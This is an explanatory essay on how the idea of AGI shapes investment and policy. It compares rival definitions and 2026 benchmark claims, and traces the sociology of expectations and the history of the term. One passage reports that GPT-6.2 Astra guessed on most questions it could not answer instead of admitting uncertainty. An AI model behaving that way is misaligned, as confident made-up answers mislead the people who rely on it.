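# How the idea of AGI drives investment and policy, and the risk of overpromising

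## What does AGI mean, and has it arrived?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches people across most intellectual tasks. It contrasts with narrow AI, which does one kind of thing well, such as playing chess. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across those tasks. No definition of AGI is universally accepted, and researchers and executives disagree about whether it already exists. Still, several large companies name AGI as their goal, governments have cited it in making policy, and Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the idea has "steered trillions of dollars in investment".

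Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term independently. Legg was working with the computer scientist Ben Goertzel on a book about machines that could handle many kinds of problem, and Goertzel had been considering "real AI" and "strong AI" as names, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*. Legg informally defines AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can do. Much of the later disagreement over AGI is about which things and which people that definition should cover.

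The disagreement also comes from confusing breadth with skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, wrote clumsily but would attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers that breadth enough for AGI, and in 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared that AGI was already here. He argues that predicting the next word of any text takes a good deal of knowledge about the world, so people can bring an open-ended range of requests to a model that has learned to do it. He told Musser that many people who say "AGI" today really mean superintelligence. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, uses a different standard and says a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first.

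### Four definitions, and what would prove each

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To prove that a system meets this definition, someone would have to show that it outperforms people, with little supervision, at more than half of all paid work. OpenAI did not specify whether to measure that share by occupations, hours or wages.

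Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, see two difficulties with defining AGI by economic value. Some parts of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. Law or custom might also keep a machine out of a job it could do, so its economic value would never appear. OpenAI has also used more than one definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work, and its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly included a profit test of $100 billion.

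Morris and her co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold for AGI. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task, compared with people who have the relevant skill) and on generality (how wide a range of non-physical tasks it does that well). Level 1, "Emerging", is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Level 2, "Competent", starts at the median of skilled adults, and level 3, "Expert", starts at the 90th percentile. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets level 4, now called "Exceptional", at the 99th percentile and reserves level 5 for systems that outperform everyone. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023 the team placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1. They thought level 2, "Competent AGI", came closest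 to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI, and they placed OpenAI's charter definition at level 4.

Morris and colleagues wrote that firmly classifying systems by level would need a standard set of tasks, which nobody had. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scheme treats a system as either narrow or general with nothing in between. The levels had been partly superseded by 2026, when Google DeepMind researchers switched to a list of mental faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Kahn reports that the list has ten faculties and that a system would have to match the median adult in every one.

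*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a scoring method. It defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. Its ten domains, which include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each domain is worth ten points, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from recent experience.

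Under this definition, a system that is flawless in nine domains but cannot store new memories scores 90% and is not AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, however, that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. It is plainly not enough under OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems".

The billion-dollar test comes from a March 2026 podcast, in which Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how far off an AI was that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Some reports have since credited the test to Huang, but the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that Fridman proposed it and called it ridiculous. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then lowered the bar, noting that Fridman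 had asked for a billion dollars but had not said the company had to last. Huang imagined a small app that a few billion people would use for 50 cents before the business folded. He put the odds of 100,000 AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) building Nvidia at zero percent. Huang and Nvidia have also defined AGI as passing professional exams with top-tier scores, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

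| Definition | What would prove it | What a system could pass without |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Beating people, largely unsupervised, at most paid work | Abilities that nobody pays for |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Ever having done a day's work |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks in all ten mental domains | The know-how for any particular job |
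| Fridman's test, which Huang accepted | One company worth more than $1 billion | Most other human abilities, or a company that lasts |

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

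His own company, OpenAI, was more restrained. Its official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not mention AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that emphasize AGI less than the 2018 charter did.

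Huang wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived", adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming online next. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had just called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer.

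Brockman, Nvidia and Crusoe all stood to gain from the claim that AGI had arrived. Brockman was launching a product. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, held $99 billion in shares of its own customers, and had yet to book the revenue from those 400,000 chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Crusoe was raising about $3 billion, and "the birthplace of AGI" is a better pitch to lenders than a data center. On a recent earnings call, Huang had instead described the AGI milestone as senseless and said what mattered was that AI already did profitable work and needed more computing power, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026). Both arguments support buying more chips. A motive does not make a claim false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence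 that someone else has checked.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, found Astra impressive, but he argued in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that success on a benchmark with "AGI" in its name does not prove AGI. He expected "loads of problems" with open-ended work in the real world, though he called his whole assessment very tentative. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would be very surprised if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the question itself because, without a stable definition of AGI, there is nothing to measure Astra against.

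Critics have stakes as well. Marcus co-authored the well-educated-adult definition, and since the end of 2024 he has had a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, over ten tasks. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had yet managed any of them. Not all of the tasks are a fair test of what an educated adult can do. One is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), and nearly everyone with a degree would fail it. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described supervising a model for three hours while it moved his old playlists to Spotify. But that model was GPT-5.6, so his experience is weak evidence about Astra.

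### One set of systems, several verdicts

Test results from late 2026 show how informed people can disagree about the same AI systems. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved using AI. On DeepMind's ladder, the proof is evidence of extraordinary performance on one kind of task, but a general rating depends on most tasks. On the well-educated-adult scale, the proof adds nothing, because GPT-5 already had the maximum ten points for mathematics in 2025.

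Brockman's favourite evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the goal while exploring. When the test came out, the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Six months later Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the software that surrounds a model and passes information to and from it. In November the updated GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. None of the four definitions settles whether the candidate for AGI is the model alone or the model plus its harness. ARC Prize found that Astra beat human performance on 96% of the levels, but still said it was "not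 claiming that it is AGI". Walsh's explanation is that the puzzles measure how efficiently a system adapts to something new, which is one part of intelligence.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to what OpenAI's charter describes. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients once paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the test, reported 2.5% for the best agent. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model of the September declarations. Anthropic is OpenAI's main rival, so it has an interest in this comparison. Even its own best figure falls short of "most" work, and the index covers only jobs that a freelancer can do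 remotely. The charter also says "outperform", while the index counts work that is only as good as a human's. But the rapid rise from 2.5% suggests that the shortfall may not last.

Definitions of AGI also differ in how much they penalize a system for making things up. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). Its October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4% (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). Morris and colleagues would count a high rate against a system because they consider breadth insufficient without reliable correctness. Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct points under memory retrieval, where GPT-5 scored four out of ten. The rate hardly matters to Agüera y Arcas, who looks at breadth.

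None of these numbers is evidence about the billion-dollar company. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that "it's a hypothetical" until somebody builds one with an AI model or an agent builds one alone.

### The illusion of consensus

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) described this confusion a year before Astra. It used the term "illusion of consensus" for cases where people share a term and so seem to agree about goals that they in fact dispute. Brockman, Lochmiller and Huang appeared to be confirming one another in September, but Huang's post didn't define AGI, and Brockman had called the idea fuzzy. Even a sceptical article in The Next Web gave the wording of OpenAI's charter as "generally smarter than humans", when the charter actually refers to economically valuable work.

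The paper accepts that concepts can be disputed. Scholars have debated the meaning of privacy and fairness for decades, and this debate helps both concepts adapt to new circumstances. The paper objects when a familiar word hides the dispute, because then nobody debates what the goal should be.

They describe five more traps that talk of AGI makes worse. "Supercharging bad science" happens when researchers build experiments on concepts so vague that no result could refute them. "Presuming value-neutrality" means passing off a political or ethical choice as a technical one. Johnson's complaint about the charter, that someone has to decide which work counts as valuable, points to this problem. In a "goal lottery", incentives or luck decide what a field pursues, rather than merit. They give OpenAI's economic definition and the race for top benchmark scores as examples, and they are wary of the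 ARC tests for that reason. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. "Normalized exclusion" means leaving whole communities and academic disciplines out of the decision about what to build.

They propose replacing the one grand goal with many specific goals, which more kinds of people would help choose. They doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough, though they credit the DeepMind team with separating disagreements that others blur and admit they cannot rule out that such work might succeed. In their view, people like AGI as a goal largely because it is single and unifying, and the word now carries so much cultural weight that interested parties can project utopia or catastrophe onto it to ask for more power and resources.

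The argument rests on examples, with no measurement of how much research the term has misdirected and no comparison with a field that has no such goal. The events of September lend it some support. DeepMind's levels were almost three years old by then and the well-educated-adult score was almost a year old, but neither Brockman nor Huang used either measure in his reported remarks.

### Three questions in one

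"Has AGI arrived?" combines two questions that can have different answers: what current systems can do, and whether "AGI" is a useful concept. Researchers can answer the first by testing one ability at a time, though the findings go out of date within months. Test scores have little bearing on the second. Morris and colleagues think a shared scale helps people compare models and assess risks, while Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the word does more harm than good. Altman's remark about marketing is also a judgment about the word, so someone can agree with it and still find Astra astonishing.

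Nobody can say whether a system has reached AGI without a threshold and a way to measure it. Once those are named, the answers are fairly plain. By Agüera y Arcas's standard of breadth, AGI has been here since at least 2023. The Remote Labor Index suggests that AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it has not arrived. GPT-5 fell 43 points short on the well-educated-adult test, though that result cannot be assumed to apply to the models of late 2026. The company that Fridman's test requires does not seem to exist.

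How much the AGI threshold matters depends on who is asking. Two companies that have written "AGI" into a contract cannot ignore it, but an investor who wants to know whether a data centre will pay for itself can look instead at what customers will pay for the systems to do.

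## How can a technology move money and people before it exists?

Investors, engineers and governments often have to commit to a technology before anyone can test or buy it, so they rely mostly on what other people say it will do. Sociologists of technology call a public statement about a future technology an expectation when others act on it now. A statement is performative if it helps bring about what it describes. For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure if depositors believe it and withdraw their money. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, thought expectations matter most before a product has shown its value, when someone has to keep the investment going.

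### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. Somebody describes, often vaguely, what a technology could do. If enough people find this plausible, they begin to treat it as something that ought to happen, and whoever made the promise has to keep it. Managers and funders divide the vague picture into functions that engineers can work on, and set aside money and staff. That gives the project some protection, since nobody expects results at once. The money attracts rivals, and each can point to the others as proof that the field is serious.

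By then, a company that pulls out has to write off what it has spent, and it will look foolish if a competitor succeeds. Results lead to a new and usually narrower promise, and the cycle starts again. The gap between promise and product may shrink with each round, but it doesn't always.

Van Lente studied expectations at three scales. Inside the company AKZO, they shaped the agenda of one research project and protected it. A whole community formed around membrane technology while it was still only a possibility. The worldwide race for high-definition television illustrated the much broader promise of technology itself in Western culture. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) takes from *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) the similar idea that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come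 true.

### Moore's law, from forecast to timetable

The standard example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will keep doubling at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmakers Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel, first made the forecast in a 1965 magazine article. Mollick (2006) explains that it began as an argument about cost. A silicon wafer costs about the same to make however many components it holds, so packing in more of them makes each one cheaper. But complex chips are also more likely to contain a flaw that ruins them, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number of components per chip. Moore plotted that number for the previous few years, found that it had doubled annually, and forecast 65,000 components by 1975. His graph had five points, and the last was a product that Fairchild had not yet released.

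Moore's forecast came true, but people took longer to accept it. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, and he later recalled of the revision, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". In 1977 Robert Noyce, his partner at Intel, published articles in *Science* and *Scientific American* that reused Moore's graph. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what factories could make, and had left 1965 to 1968 blank because he could find hardly any. Noyce's label dropped that qualification, so readers saw nearly 20 years of unbroken growth. Mollick believes these articles established the law in the public mind, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial.

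Once chipmakers believed the forecast, it became a requirement. Chipmakers need other companies to develop the materials and equipment for making smaller circuits, so Intel needed its suppliers to believe in Moore's law too. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his closest associates promoted the law heavily across the industry and established the national and international technology roadmap. With a shared timetable, an equipment maker knows what it must have ready and by when, and a chipmaker can design a product for a machine that doesn't exist yet.

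Competition made the timetable hard to abandon. By the early 1980s the industry had settled on a few production methods, which made it easier for new companies to enter, and on a few main products. The most important was DRAM, the standard computer memory. One company's DRAM was a good substitute for another's, so customers chose largely on price, and a new generation with four times the capacity appeared every two to three years. A manufacturer that skipped a generation would have had to compete against cheaper memory, so even a manager who doubted Moore's law had reason to keep up with it. Mollick thinks foreign competition was critical to maintaining the pace. He plotted 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that density doubled about every 26 months.

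The Computer History Museum, in *Fairchild Semiconductor*, calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is perhaps half right. Chips improved fastest in the decade before anyone seems to have planned by the law, so belief in it did not start the progress or explain its speed. Progress became more regular afterwards. Earlier versions of the law had lasted only a few years before Moore or others modified them, while the 26-month version held for almost two decades. Belief in the law may have helped by coordinating companies that had to move together, but stable production methods and competition on price would also have made progress steadier.

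Historians also disagree about what Moore intended. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* describes Moore's law as a tool he designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Mollick, drawing on interviews with Moore, describes an engineer who revised his forecast casually because he didn't think it mattered. Moore may have revised it casually in 1975 and only later started using it strategically.

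### Why people believe it

The cycle from promise to requirement depends on people accepting a promise before there is much evidence for it. The sociologist Jens Beckert explained how this can happen in *Imagined Futures* (2016). As *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes his idea, people making economic decisions rely on "fictional expectations" when the future is too uncertain to calculate. These expectations are imagined, but not necessarily false. An investor who can't work out the odds that a machine will exist in ten years may still imagine a world that has it and act as if that world were coming.

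Beckert's idea concerns economic decisions. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim asked why whole countries commit to a technology, and compared how the United States and South Korea promoted nuclear power. They used the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people hope to reach through science and technology. Because an imaginary is about how people ought to live as well as what engineers can build, it is harder to give up than a forecast. A government will find it more awkward to cancel an over-budget reactor, for example, if it has told voters that nuclear power makes the country modern.

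Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for an earlier stage, when only a small group at the frontier of a technology holds the vision. Its members claim the authority to tell everyone else which futures are possible and which are desirable. Their vision becomes an imaginary only if institutions and the public take it up.

Barkett applies these ideas to two essays by the heads of rival AI companies: *The Intelligence Age*, which Sam Altman of OpenAI published on September 23, 2024, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic published that October. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both, although Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and reads like prophecy, while Amodei's is ten times as long and full of scientific caution.

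Barkett considers "self-exemption" the most revealing of these. A writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then forecasts a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness. Both men also use "teleological naturalization", which presents AGI as the next stage of history and so hides the choices of particular companies and investors. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" in two sentences and sums up decades of competing research as "deep learning worked". "Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a risk without letting it change the forecast. Altman concedes that AI will change jobs but says he doesn't fear people will run out of things to do. "Implicit indispensability" means describing a future that nobody could reach without the company, while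 hardly presenting the company as a business. Neither essay mentions competitors or revenue.

Barkett reasons that rivals have an incentive to sound different, so the resemblance probably reflects the position that both companies occupy. Two texts are limited evidence for this. The essays appeared within weeks of each other, and Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the likeness. Without a comparison with leaders in other positions, it is also hard to know whether these moves are peculiar to AI companies or appear in most optimistic writing about technology.

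Barkett's reading of Amodei can also be challenged. Barkett says an admission of uncertainty is real only if it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei seems to meet this test, because he lists five things that would limit even a very capable AI, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data, and uses them to identify where extra intelligence would stop helping. Barkett replies that the list mainly makes Amodei's optimism seem calculated. Barkett also acknowledges that the study covers how two people made a promise but not how readers responded, and the cycle depends on others accepting the promise.

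### Deep hype and the uses of vagueness

Ordinary hype tends to be short-lived. People get excited about a product, it disappoints them, and they move on. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is different and proposes the term "deep hype" for long-running promises of civilisational change that people can hardly check in the present. Nine kinds of uncertainty sustain it, four about the technology itself ("constitutive") and five about its effects ("consequential").

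| Uncertainty | What remains open | Example that Belsunces Gonçalves gives |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual (constitutive) | What "general" means | Most papers on AGI never define it |
| Application (constitutive) | What people would use AGI for | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on cures, new energy sources and colonising the galaxy |
| Temporal (constitutive) | When it will arrive | Altman's "a few thousand days" to superintelligence |
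| Value (constitutive) | How it would make money | The reported $100 billion profit test |
| Governance (consequential) | Who should control it | Calls for safety rules, against investors who oppose regulation |
| Economic (consequential) | What happens to prices and jobs | Altman's forecast that many goods will become far cheaper |
| Geopolitical (consequential) | Whether one country could dominate | Talk of an arms race between the US and China |
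| Existential (consequential) | Whether it saves humanity or ends it | Ben Goertzel's uploaded minds, against warnings of extinction |
| Ethical (consequential) | What the future justifies now | The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI costs lives |

Vagueness can prolong a promise by widening its audience, because a doctor, a general and a fund manager can each imagine the AGI that would suit them. Technologies with loosely defined uses produce more varied expectations, according to van Lente, Spitters and Peine's *Comparing technological hype cycles*, cited by Belsunces Gonçalves. Vagueness also helps a promise survive failure. The promise of a drug for one disease ends if the drug fails its trial, but a promoter of AGI who is disappointed by progress in medicine can talk about programming instead. A vague date has a similar effect, because AGI can seem close enough to make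 investors hurry but distant enough that nobody has to deliver it this year.

The history of Moore's law partly supports this. Writers have given the doubling time as one year, eighteen months and two years, and have applied it to components, memory density and processor speed. Mollick argues that these changes made the law seem accurate for so long. Still, each version was precise enough for someone to count transistors and find it wrong, whereas nobody can test a prediction about AGI that way without first picking a definition.

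This is in tension with van Lente's cycle, in which a vague promise has to become specific before engineers can work on it. AGI's promoters seem to get around this by keeping the final goal vague and making only the next step specific. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which suggested that larger models perform better. Companies can act on that by buying more chips.

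Deep hype is a theoretical proposal based on selected public statements, with no data on how investors decided. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that the ambiguity over AGI's value "is no accident", but public statements are weak evidence of intent, since people are also vague when they don't know the answer. Belsunces Gonçalves also misdates the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023. The letter came out in March of that year.

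### Does the promise cause the investment?

When a company promises AGI and then raises several billion dollars, the promise may have persuaded the investors. Or they may have invested because they saw the company's models improving and customers paying for them, in which case the promise only described progress they could already see.

The two explanations predict different things. If promises attract the money, funding should rise after a bold announcement even when test scores and sales haven't moved, and fall when the promoter loses credibility even though the product works as well as before. Of two companies with similar models and revenue, the one that talks about AGI should also raise more money or get better terms. If investors are responding to visible progress, funding should follow test scores and sales, and announcements alone should make little difference. Some investors also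 write down their reasons, and if a lender's projections rely only on existing customers, the prospect of AGI wasn't needed to justify the loan.

Neither Belsunces Gonçalves nor Barkett runs a test of this kind. *Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) comes closer, with a long case study of advanced biomass gasification, a way of getting energy from plant matter. It covers developments since the late 1970s, including two cycles of hype and disappointment and a period of slower, contested development. Expectations mainly followed changes in the surrounding context, and depended less on technical progress or on earlier expectations. This fits poorly with both the idea that expectations simply report technical progress and the idea that hype feeds itself. The finding doesn't show how much money the expectations moved.

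The test is especially hard to apply to AI, because promise and progress tend to arrive together. When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", OpenAI was launching a model with remarkable scores, and anyone who invested the following week could have been responding to either. Belsunces Gonçalves concedes that the promise of AGI gains credibility from the visible success of generative AI. Visible progress can't fully replace a promise, because test scores measure what a model can do today, but a data centre has to earn money for years. Someone has to guess whether the trend will continue, as Moore did when he extended five points by a decade. It is more realistic to ask how much of an investment depends on that guess. If Brown and Michael are right, that share should fall as paying customers appear.

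### Can anyone refute it, and can the promise be true?

As it stands, the concept of deep hype fits almost any event. Claims that AGI is near can be read as creating urgency, claims that it is far off as avoiding accountability, and both utopian forecasts and warnings of extinction count as hype. This makes the concept hard to prove wrong, which is the same complaint Belsunces Gonçalves makes about AGI.

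Parts of the idea are testable, however. The claim that people can hardly check AGI promises in the present is too sweeping even for the paper's own examples. In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents would soon join the workforce, and measures such as the Remote Labor Index now provide evidence about that. Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 includes a date, although neither outcome would refute a 50% forecast. Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as perpetually just out of reach, yet Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September 2026 that it had arrived. A defender of the idea could answer that promoters will now promise superintelligence instead. They may, but the defender would need to say beforehand what would count against the idea.

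A direct comparison could test the claim that vagueness prolongs a promise. If the claim is right, funding for vaguely defined technologies should outlast funding for precisely defined ones with similar technical records. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces as similar cases but does not compare them. Fusion seems to count against the claim, because its promise has lasted for decades even though its goal, a power station that produces more electricity than it uses, is quite clear.

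A performative promise can still be true. Moore's law attracted money, organised an industry and served Intel's interests, and chips did improve. According to the Computer History Museum, chips with 30 billion transistors were still keeping to Moore's 1975 forecast in 2017. Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as a fiction partly on the ground that "it is not technically feasible". Whether AGI is feasible depends on what engineers can build, which no study of rhetoric can settle. The assumption that it isn't feasible was contested in 2025, and the AI results of late 2026 have made it riskier.

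Belief in a technology can bring in money and staff and set a timetable, but it can't make a device work. Moore's 1975 revision rested on charge-coupled devices, a new kind of memory chip that industry insiders expected to be widely available by the end of the decade. He thought these chips would pack components so tightly that clever design could add little more, so the doubling time would stretch to two years by about 1980. The devices turned out to be sensitive to natural background radiation and failed as memory. The slowdown Moore had forecast came almost immediately, and chips ended up with fewer components than he had predicted.

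## How did AGI become a company goal and a contract term?

Mark Gubrud coined "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper warning about war. Most of the paper concerns tiny machines that could copy themselves and produce weapons in enormous numbers. Near the end, it describes AI as another route to the same danger. Gubrud observed that people, more than materials or technology, had limited military production during the Cold War. They got tired, made mistakes and resisted "being herded into senseless wars". A general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit, and rival powers would then feel pressure to arm quickly and strike first.

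Gubrud defined advanced AGI fairly concretely, as AI that would rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The AI didn't have to be conscious or work like a brain. Gubrud expected wage labour and global markets to disappear, and asked who would look after the people who had lived on wages.

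People often date the term to 2007 instead. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, writes that Shane Legg independently suggested the name to Ben Goertzel that year. That date is about five years too late, since Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, puts the exchange in "2002 or so". Goertzel thought "Real AI" was too controversial a title for the book he was editing with Cassio Pennachin, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, who had worked for him at the AI start-up Webmind, suggested the name. Goertzel didn't love it but found nothing better, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

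The book's publication date is less certain, as Goertzel gives 2005 and Heaven gives 2007. Goertzel's dates aren't always reliable, since he also places the second AGI conference in 2010, although the annual series began in 2008. If Heaven is right, the term reached the public in 2007, a decade after Gubrud used it.

Legg told Heaven that he'd had no especially clear definition in mind and hadn't thought he needed one, because he was thinking of AGI "more as a field of study, rather than an artifact". Goertzel admitted that "general" was a problematic word, since no real intelligence is totally general. This vagueness mattered little for a book title or a field of study, but a contract that changes when AGI arrives needs a way to determine when that has happened.

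### From a conference to two companies

Goertzel thinks the term "AGI" might have faded if he had done no more than publish a book. He gives much of the credit for its survival to the Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, which he helped set up in 2008. Its organisers often coordinated it with the major mainstream AI meetings, and more students came every year.

Legg took the term to DeepMind, which he founded in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That August, Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco about approaches to building AGI. In an account of the talk published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he hesitates just before saying the term. He had reason to hesitate. Legg remembers "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences" then, and Andrew Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain, told Heaven that he had thought the idea was loony.

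Despite the skepticism, AGI attracted investment because a few rich people were already interested. One was the investor Peter Thiel. Goertzel, who did some work for Thiel's hedge fund in the years before the book came out, says he tried to drum AGI into Thiel's head. Meanwhile, Eliezer Yudkowsky was telling Thiel that AGI would kill everybody. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and Thiel was an early donor. By Heaven's account, Yudkowsky also introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of the company's first big investors. In 2015 Thiel and Elon Musk were instrumental in setting up OpenAI, so Thiel had now helped fund two companies that meant to build AGI as well as an institute that warned about it.

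The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought Yudkowsky's concerns to a wider audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Goertzel recalls that Bill Gates, Musk and many others in the industry read it, whether or not they agreed. The warnings seem to have led some people to build AGI as well as others to criticize it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had got many people at OpenAI interested in it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues more broadly that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Altman's remark supports a narrower version of this claim. Yudkowsky helped interest founders and a funder in AGI, but companies also needed chips, data and working models.

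OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, made AGI an official company goal by committing OpenAI to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". A goal that is still ahead also helps with hiring. An anonymous senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. If it is any further off, the company can't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm known for high pay, and if it is much closer, "what's the point?" The executive may have been half joking.

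### How a small network became institutions

By the early 2020s, people worried about AGI could make a whole career inside organisations that shared their concern. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how this works and argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. One of these groups is effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. The study examines how the community shapes its members and ideas through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

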